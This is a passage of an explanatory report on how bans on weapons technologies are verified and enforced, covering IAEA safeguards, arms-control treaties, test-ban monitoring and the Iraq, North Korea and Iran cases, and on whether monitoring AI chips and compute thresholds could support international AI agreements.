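# Enforcing bans on weapons technologies, and whether monitoring of computing can extend them to AI

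## What does enforcing a ban on a technology involve?

States restrict weapons technologies through treaties and national laws. Some treaties ban a class of weapon, while others cap the number each party may hold. Export laws bar certain buyers from getting the materials and machines for making weapons. Researchers have proposed similar restrictions for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the proposals depend on tracking the specialised chips that AI runs on. All these restrictions are only as effective as their enforcement, which involves checking what the parties do, judging whether any of them has broken the rules, and responding if one has.

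Enforcement is hard mainly because the technologies are dual-use, meaning the same goods, software or knowledge have both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Vaccine makers and biological weapons makers need much of the same equipment. Governments can therefore rarely get rid of a technology altogether, so they need a way to tell permitted from forbidden uses in places that another state controls.

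### Bans, limits and export laws

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, are bans. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 193 states as members of the chemical convention. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any that they have. Inspectors can prove a breach of such a ban by finding a single hidden shell, but no state can prove that it has none.

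When a treaty limits the number of weapons, inspectors have to count them. The START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, let each side keep many of its missiles. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, points out that without an agreed baseline it could be very difficult to establish later quantities of anything. Under New START, whose term ran from 2011 to 2026, each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year, and by early 2014 the two had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications about their weapons.

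Under an export law, a government forbids companies in its jurisdiction to send listed goods abroad without an export licence, which is permission to send a given item to a given buyer for a given use. The buyer's government does not have to agree to the law or accept inspections. Exporting states coordinate through groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus, though Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates. At best, an export law makes a weapon slower and more expensive to build, without obliging the buyer to stop trying.

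Most regimes combine these tools. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, most states have renounced nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for, inspects and monitors nuclear material. Supplier states also restrict exports of enrichment equipment.

### The four steps of enforcement

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. It also warns that verification cannot substitute for credible enforcement measures. Ifft reduces the subject to whether illegal activity can be detected, who decides that it is illegal, and what the response should be. He adds that the obligations need exact wording. Enforcement therefore requires a rule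 that inspectors can check, timely detection, an agreed judgment that a breach occurred, and a response severe enough to deter breaches.

Writing a rule that can be checked takes detailed definitions. START I contained 124 of them and New START 90. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows why they are needed. It required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating SS-23s of its own, and the United States learned for the first time that East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, none of them parties to the treaty, all had the missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) recounts that the Soviet Union had itself insisted on provisions for American missiles held by European allies, and it was now debatable whether the missiles in Eastern Europe put Moscow in breach. Better satellites would not have settled the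 dispute, because it was about what the treaty covered. In some areas a clear line is hard to draw at all. A nuclear test either happens or does not, but the biological convention permits defensive research and forbids offensive work, and the two can look alike from the outside.

Detection has to come early enough for the other parties to respond. How early depends on how fast the violator gains from cheating. A year's warning is ample if a state needs five years to build a weapon, but detection after the weapon is finished comes too late to stop it. Detection does not have to be perfect, however. UNIDIR notes that a cheating state can never be certain whether, or for how long, its actions will go unnoticed, and that several independent sources of information add to its uncertainty. Small, easily hidden items are the hardest to detect. Ifft considers it unreasonable to expect anyone to certify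 with complete confidence that no secret nuclear warheads exist anywhere.

Once evidence has been gathered, someone still has to decide whether it shows a breach, and between states there is usually no court that all sides will obey. The commissions that handled disputes under the START treaties worked by consensus, so the accused state had a vote. The IAEA can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Evidence from a single state tends to convince fewer people than that state expects. In the 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade many of its allies, and the episode damaged the credibility of later American claims, according to Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After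 Detection—What?"*. Roberts also remarks that other governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to commit to punishing anyone.

The classic work on responding to violations is by Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In a 1961 essay, he distinguished two military responses. A restorative response puts the injured side back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by rebuilding the weapons it gave up. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than before. He argued that restoration alone deters poorly, because a violator gains if it goes undetected and loses nothing if it is caught.

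A simple formula, which is not Iklé's own, makes the point exact. Let G be what a violator gains if it gets away with cheating, C the cost that a response imposes on it, and p the probability that it meets a response at all. Its expected return is

(1 − p) × G − p × C.

A purely restorative response imposes no penalty, so C is zero and a cheater gains on average whenever p is below 1. To deter cheating, C must exceed G × (1 − p) / p, which is one-ninth of the gain if p is 90% and nine times the gain if p is 10%. The probability p is the product of three others: the chance of detection, the chance that the other parties then agree there was a breach, and the chance that they then act. If these were 90%, 50% and 50%, for example, p would be about 22%, and the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain despite excellent detection. If any of the three is zero, no threatened penalty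 is large enough to deter cheating.

The formula assumes that a violator weighs the consequences. According to UNIDIR's handbook, verification can do little against a state that does not care about getting caught. Punishment also burdens the states that carry it out. Iklé thought that they must be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. States that a violation does not threaten have little reason to accept that burden. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear breaches, and East Asian governments little interest in Iraq's. Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. Roberts was somewhat more hopeful. He counted more than 30 arms control measures that the United States had joined since Iklé wrote, many with specialised bodies for handling disputes, and took this as a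 sign that violations had not discredited arms control as a whole.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how little a rule achieves without the other steps. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly kept developing the weapons. Outsiders learned of the programme from defectors and from an anthrax leak that killed people nearby. Inspectors might have found it sooner, but Moscow could have described the work as defensive research, which the convention allows. A complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Without an agreed judgment, Moscow would have had no collective response to fear.

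### What there is to count in AI

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that checking rules on AI resembles arms control more than everyday supervision, because those who hold the information have strong reasons to keep it secret. States fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, and companies fear losing technical secrets to competitors. Software also leaves few traces that an outsider can see, so proposals for AI agreements concentrate on the hardware it runs on, which is easier to observe.

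An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. A cluster is a group of these chips, sometimes many thousands, with network links fast enough for them to work on one job, either training or inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) over a huge body of data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can do either, so AI hardware is dual-use, much like an enrichment plant, and counting the chips in a building does not show what they are computing.

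Engineers measure the amount of calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP. "Compute" is the general word for the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

A compute threshold is a quantity of compute above which a rule applies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can set the threshold as a total in FLOP, which suits a training run, or as a speed in FLOP/s, which suits a cluster. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of the first kind. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), in *European Commission publishes guidelines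 on obligations for general purpose AI models*. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer has extra duties and may contest the classification by showing that the model poses no systemic risk.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives the formula by which developers can work out where they stand:

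training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time.

The calculation includes the share of peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Training runs for language models typically reach between 20% and 60% of peak. If 10,000 H100s, each with a peak close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, run at 40% of peak, together they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

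The same total is within reach of a smaller cluster that runs for longer. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). Scaling their figure down, and holding the share of peak at 40%, gives these rough values:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
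| 100,000 | 3 days | 130 MW |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 13 MW |
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 1.3 MW |
| 100 | 8 years | 0.13 MW |

The table shows that a cheat with a small site is harder to find but has to stay hidden for longer, which gives inspectors more time. If the site is very large, the cheat can finish before a slow inspectorate has agreed to an inspection.

Even a formula this simple requires decisions about what to count. The Commission counts the compute a developer spends generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It does not count failed experiments, or the training of a "parent" model whose abilities the developer then transfers to a smaller one (distillation). It also allows estimates to be off by 30%. These are reasonable choices for a law that imposes paperwork and safety duties, but in a treaty, rivals could look for a loophole in each exclusion, much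 as with the SS-23s.

The later steps are also easier in the European case. A developer over the threshold must notify the Commission, the Commission decides the classification, and its guidelines provide for fines from 2 August 2026. No body has comparable powers over the United States or China. Koopmanschap and Barten, like much of the technical literature on AI agreements, end their analysis at detection and leave the response to others.

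The case for monitoring chips rests on a comparison with nuclear material. A state cannot build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, however good its physicists are, so inspectors who can account for the material learn a great deal about who is building one. The most advanced AI may depend on chips in a similar way, so tracking chips might show who is building it. The comparison is weakest on how long tracking would stay effective. Physics largely fixes how much fissile material a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. If it fell tenfold, 1,000 chips could do in 29 days what had taken 10,000 chips the same time.

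## How are nuclear treaties checked, and what did the checks catch?

States have more experience verifying nuclear treaties than any other kind of arms agreement. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sorts these treaties into three groups. Non-proliferation treaties commit states without nuclear weapons never to make them, and inspectors check this mainly by tracking uranium and plutonium. Arms limitation treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, restricted the numbers or types of weapons they could deploy, which inspectors checked mainly by counting missiles and bombers. Test bans forbid some or all nuclear explosions, and analysts check them by looking for the waves and airborne particles that an explosion sends out.

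### Safeguards on nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other party must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all its nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency also checks particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states.

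Baker notes that getting this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can chemically separate it from the spent fuel.

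Safeguards begin when a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA the design of each facility that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the building, since an undeclared pipe or door could let material leave unmeasured. Under the original rule, Code 3.1, a state normally had until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived to submit a design. The modified rule requires a report as soon as the state decides to build. In its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA names Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities under comprehensive safeguards that does not apply the modified rule.

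The next step is accounting, which resembles a bank audit. Typically once a year, the operator of a plant measures everything in it and inspectors measure a sample again. They then work out the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If measurements were perfect, any figure above zero would mean that material had been lost or stolen. But instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes, so inspectors have to judge whether the figure is too large for these causes to explain. This is easy at a small reactor, where they can count the fuel rods, and hard at a plant that handles liquids and powders in bulk. If a reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, its margin of error would be 80 kg, which is enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard.

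Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness. Inspectors measure a container once and close it with a seal that should show any tampering. On later visits they check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. Cameras record movements at doors, storage ponds and loading points. Together they preserve "continuity of knowledge", the agency's term for an unbroken record showing that the material it counted last time is still there. If the record breaks, inspectors have to find the material and measure it again.

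During an inspection, IAEA staff compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They may also use environmental sampling, which means wiping surfaces with cotton cloths to collect the tiny particles that nuclear processing releases. These particles are very hard to clean up completely, and a single one can reveal how far its uranium was enriched. If a plant has declared enrichment only up to 5%, the state would need to explain a particle enriched to 60%.

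All these methods work best at sites that the state has declared. To find undeclared ones, the IAEA relies on satellite images, trade data, environmental samples and tips from national intelligence agencies. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors wider access. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts, relevant research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit most of these places at 24 hours' notice, and buildings on a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice or less. The older agreements allowed "special inspections" elsewhere, but asking for one amounted to a public accusation. Baker finds that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the protocol, because doing so is politically much easier.

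### Significant quantities and deadlines

The NPT forbids diverting nuclear material to weapons, but inspectors cannot measure "peaceful use" directly, so the IAEA set an amount and a deadline to check against. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly how much material is needed before the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", in the words of the agency's glossary. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the definition and the values. The deadlines, called timeliness goals, are the agency's targets for how soon it should detect that such an amount has gone missing.

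| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | Same as above | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the deliberately pessimistic assumptions behind them: the state already has the secret workshops it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts. It could then turn separated plutonium into bomb parts in days or weeks. Low-enriched uranium would need months of further enrichment, so inspectors have longer to detect a diversion.

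Once there is a quantity to look for, inspectors can calculate how many items to check. Suppose a store holds N sealed cans and a state would have to empty r of them to obtain one significant quantity. To keep the chance of missing the theft down to β, inspectors need to measure about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/r)) cans.

If 100 cans each hold 2 kg of plutonium, a thief has to empty four to get 8 kg. To have a 90% chance of detecting that theft, inspectors must measure 44 cans. If each can holds only half a kilogram, the thief has to empty 16, and inspectors need to measure only 14. Without a stated quantity to detect, nobody could work out how many cans a thief would have to empty, or how much inspection was adequate.

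The values are conventions, not physical limits. They allow for losses in manufacturing, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. A state could try to stay below the threshold by taking a little at a time, so inspectors track MUF over several years as well as at each audit.

### Counting missiles

The first American-Soviet arms limitation treaties, in the 1970s, relied largely on satellites. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot count the warheads on the missile inside and may miss missiles carried on trucks. The INF Treaty of 1987 therefore added inspections. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction, returned to bases at short notice and kept a constant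 watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. The treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, after 13 years.

New START set limits instead of a ban. Each side could have:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads, counting those actually on deployed missiles and one for each deployed bomber
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not

Verification began with a shared database. Every six months, each side sent the other the numbers and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, and it reported any changes in between, usually within days. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identification number. Each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places such as storage and repair sites.

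Inspectors named the missile base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. The hosts then stated how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile. The hosts removed its nose cone, keeping the warheads under covers that hid their design, and the inspectors counted the objects. If the hosts declared an object non-nuclear, the inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm it.

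A few inspections could cover a large force because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random inspections a year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile in a year and an 88% chance over two years. Satellites monitored the areas between inspections, and both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them. A missile found somewhere other than its location in the database would itself have been evidence of a breach.

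*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest, at about 59, followed by New START at 57, the INF Treaty at 54 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 49. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The scores come from a two-day research exercise and depend on weights the team chose, so small differences mean little. They measure what the parties agreed to, not how long the agreements lasted, and none of the top four is still operating.

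### Listening for nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need, so they banned tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also covers underground tests, but it can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Baker counted eight that had not done so as of early 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The treaty's sensor network is operating even though the treaty is not in force.

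The network has about 300 stations of four types. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and pressure sensors detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and some also look for radioactive gas. Analysts locate an event by comparing when its waves reached different stations. They can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by the mixture of waves, because an explosion pushes outward in every direction while an earthquake slides rock along a fault. Radioactive material that leaks from the site can then confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

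The designers wanted the network to detect a blast of about one kiloton anywhere on Earth. A kiloton equals the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15. In much of the northern hemisphere, the network can detect considerably smaller blasts. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon.

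Very small tests are harder to detect. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however weak, but the signal from a blast of a few tonnes can be lost among those from mining explosions and minor earthquakes. A state could also muffle a larger test by detonating it in a large underground cavity. On-site inspections would help settle doubtful cases, but states can demand them only once the treaty is in force. Baker found no clear violation of any test ban up to 2023. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States now accuses China of conducting a prohibited test in 2020. At the conference, China said that it honours its moratorium on testing. In May 2026 the United States, France and the United Kingdom backed work to make tests "of any yield" detectable, which implies that some are not detectable today.

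### Iraq, and the failure that changed safeguards

Baker finds that, up to 2023, the strongest widely used verification system in each group of treaties had no known major failure. For non-proliferation, that system was safeguards with the Additional Protocol. However, there were few attempts at serious violations, and some violations may have gone undiscovered. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, most seriously in Iraq.

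Iraq was a party to the NPT. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found nothing wrong with the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. One of its methods used large electromagnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it, so few outsiders were looking for it.

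After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build one bomb within months. Inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq hoped to finish before anyone noticed. The coalition's bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work.

Inspectors uncovered the enrichment programme almost a decade after it began, and only after Iraq had lost the war. By then, the Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere in the country, and a defector had told Western governments what to look for. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the giant magnets away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The crash programme came fully to light in 1995, after the official in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes defected. Inspectors had missed the enrichment programme for years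 because the rules directed them to declared material. This failure led governments to adopt the Additional Protocol and supplier states to tighten their shared export lists.

The later inspections worked. By 1994 the IAEA had destroyed the main enrichment facilities and removed the weapon-usable uranium. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators afterwards reached the same conclusion as the agency. States had again ignored an accurate finding, this time that Iraq had no active programme. The invasion weakens the incentive to cooperate with inspectors, since a state gains little from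 proving its innocence if others attack anyway.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and swabbed surfaces in the laboratory. Plutonium changes composition as it ages, and the samples indicated several rounds of separation rather than one in 1990. This suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it declared. American satellite images also showed what looked like hidden waste stores.

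The IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration within months, from traces of material, which was detection at its best. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, which allows a party to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked the country to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

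In 1994, direct talks between North Korea and the United States produced a deal. North Korea stayed in the treaty and froze its plutonium facilities under IAEA seals and cameras, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed. North Korea removed the seals, expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its final withdrawal. It did all this openly, so inspectors did not have to detect it. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the first nuclear test, in October 2006, more than 13 years after the IAEA had reported the original breach. North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017.

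In North Korea's case, the failure lay almost entirely in the response. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and the United States feared a war that could devastate South Korea, so neither was ready to impose a penalty heavy enough to stop the nuclear programme. Baker notes that four states that never joined the NPT or left it have developed nuclear weapons. Of the four, only North Korea had been a member.

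### Iran

Iran's secret enrichment work first became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed a site at Natanz. Inspectors established in 2003 that Iran had concealed parts of its programme for 18 years. Iran had signed the NPT and accepted safeguards in the 1970s, so inspectors working under the older rules had again failed to find undeclared activity. Iran could argue that Code 3.1 did not yet require it to report the Natanz plant, because the plant had received no nuclear material.

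Detection improved afterwards, but the response was slow. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused. In 2009 the United States, France and the United Kingdom publicly revealed a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had disclosed to the IAEA only days earlier.

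Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted wider inspections, and the Council suspended its sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States nevertheless withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one by one, mostly in full view of inspectors, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The agency could still measure enriched uranium at declared plants, but it could no longer monitor the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

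The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities. The inspectors therefore had an accurate and early warning about the declared material. The agency had separately been investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites since 2018 because Iran would not explain them. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that this lack of cooperation amounted to non-compliance.

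Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November. The United States and Israel began a second campaign on 28 February 2026. In the months that followed, inspectors had access to only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power station.

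The attacks damaged the plants and interrupted the agency's record of where the material was. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored the 60% uranium, but could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium remains at one site. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before a planned visit. The bombing began before inspectors could go, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

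IAEA director general Rafael Grossi reported on 13 November 2026 that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. The agency aims to detect any diversion of Iran's most enriched uranium within one month, but at the time of the report inspectors had been unable to verify that uranium for 17 months. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) puts the rest of the missing inventory at 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

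The formal response was also slow. The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the board put off the report three times after its finding of June 2025. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, with 23 members in favour, Russia, China and Niger against, and eight abstaining. The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which both hold vetoes, joined Iran in condemning the resolution.

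Iran's refusal is a clear breach of its safeguards agreement, which has no provision for suspension. Its argument still matters because other states may draw the same lesson. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. On 29 November 2026, Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi had repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. Even so, inspectors need to know exactly where a state keeps its most sensitive material, and a state that expects bombing will hesitate to tell them. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear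 doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament have discussed leaving the treaty altogether.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Flatoff and Kimball say a major reason was a sentence in the final draft stating that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference works by consensus, so its president did not put the text forward.

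The delegates had also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. They could not agree to restate a breach that inspectors had uncovered 33 years earlier and that North Korea had since confirmed with six nuclear tests. The failure changes no legal duty, as the United Nations' disarmament chief pointed out, and safeguards continue in other countries. But it shows how little countries agree on judging violations. The next conference is not due until 2031.

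### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The superpowers' bilateral treaties involved no international agency or board vote, but the two countries had the same trouble deciding whether a violation had occurred and how to respond. American officials say that Russia began flight-testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The right to inspect under the INF Treaty had lapsed in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence.

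The tests were hard to interpret because the treaty had an exception. A party could test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile at sea or in the air. In the American account, Russia tested the 9M729 to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then to less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight might have looked lawful by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a banned missile it could fire from a truck.

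The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014, but did not explain its evidence in any detail until late 2018, partly to protect its sources. By then Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied the charge, claimed that the missile's range was 480 km and accused the United States of breaching the treaty itself. NATO members backed the American finding in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

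American intelligence caught the violation, but took several years to be sure of it. The United States then withdrew from the treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia. In Iklé's terms, the withdrawal was a restorative response, because it freed the United States to build the missiles the treaty had banned. Russia kept the ones it had and faced no further penalty.

### The end of New START

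New START broke down over Russia's refusal to allow inspections, not over a hidden weapon. Both sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Western sanctions that followed, Russia refused to let them resume. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. The following month, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, though it promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

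In its compliance report for 2024, the US State Department could conclude only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Inspections and a current database would have given it far better evidence. A violation of that size would have had little military importance, but the uncertainty would grow if Russia began adding many warheads to its missiles.

New START expired in February 2026. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. Their database of 128 agreements includes 17 with independent verification from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. At the NPT conference, Russia and China urged Washington to consider Moscow's offer to respect the old limits for another year. The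 United States called instead for talks that would include China, which said it had no interest in them. Moscow's offer concerned the limits, and without inspections each side would have to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge how many warheads the other has on its missiles.

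## How are bans on chemical, biological and conventional weapons enforced?

Four non-nuclear treaties each ban a whole class of weapon for every member: the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Only the chemical convention has a permanent inspectorate. The others rely mostly on national laws, members' own reports and public disapproval, so comparing their records with that of the chemical convention gives some idea of what inspectors add.

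### Chemical lists and factory inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has about 500 employees, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, and about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

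The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical counts if someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Epibatidine is not on any of the convention's lists, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) confirms that the ban covers such a use, whether the poison comes from an animal or a laboratory.

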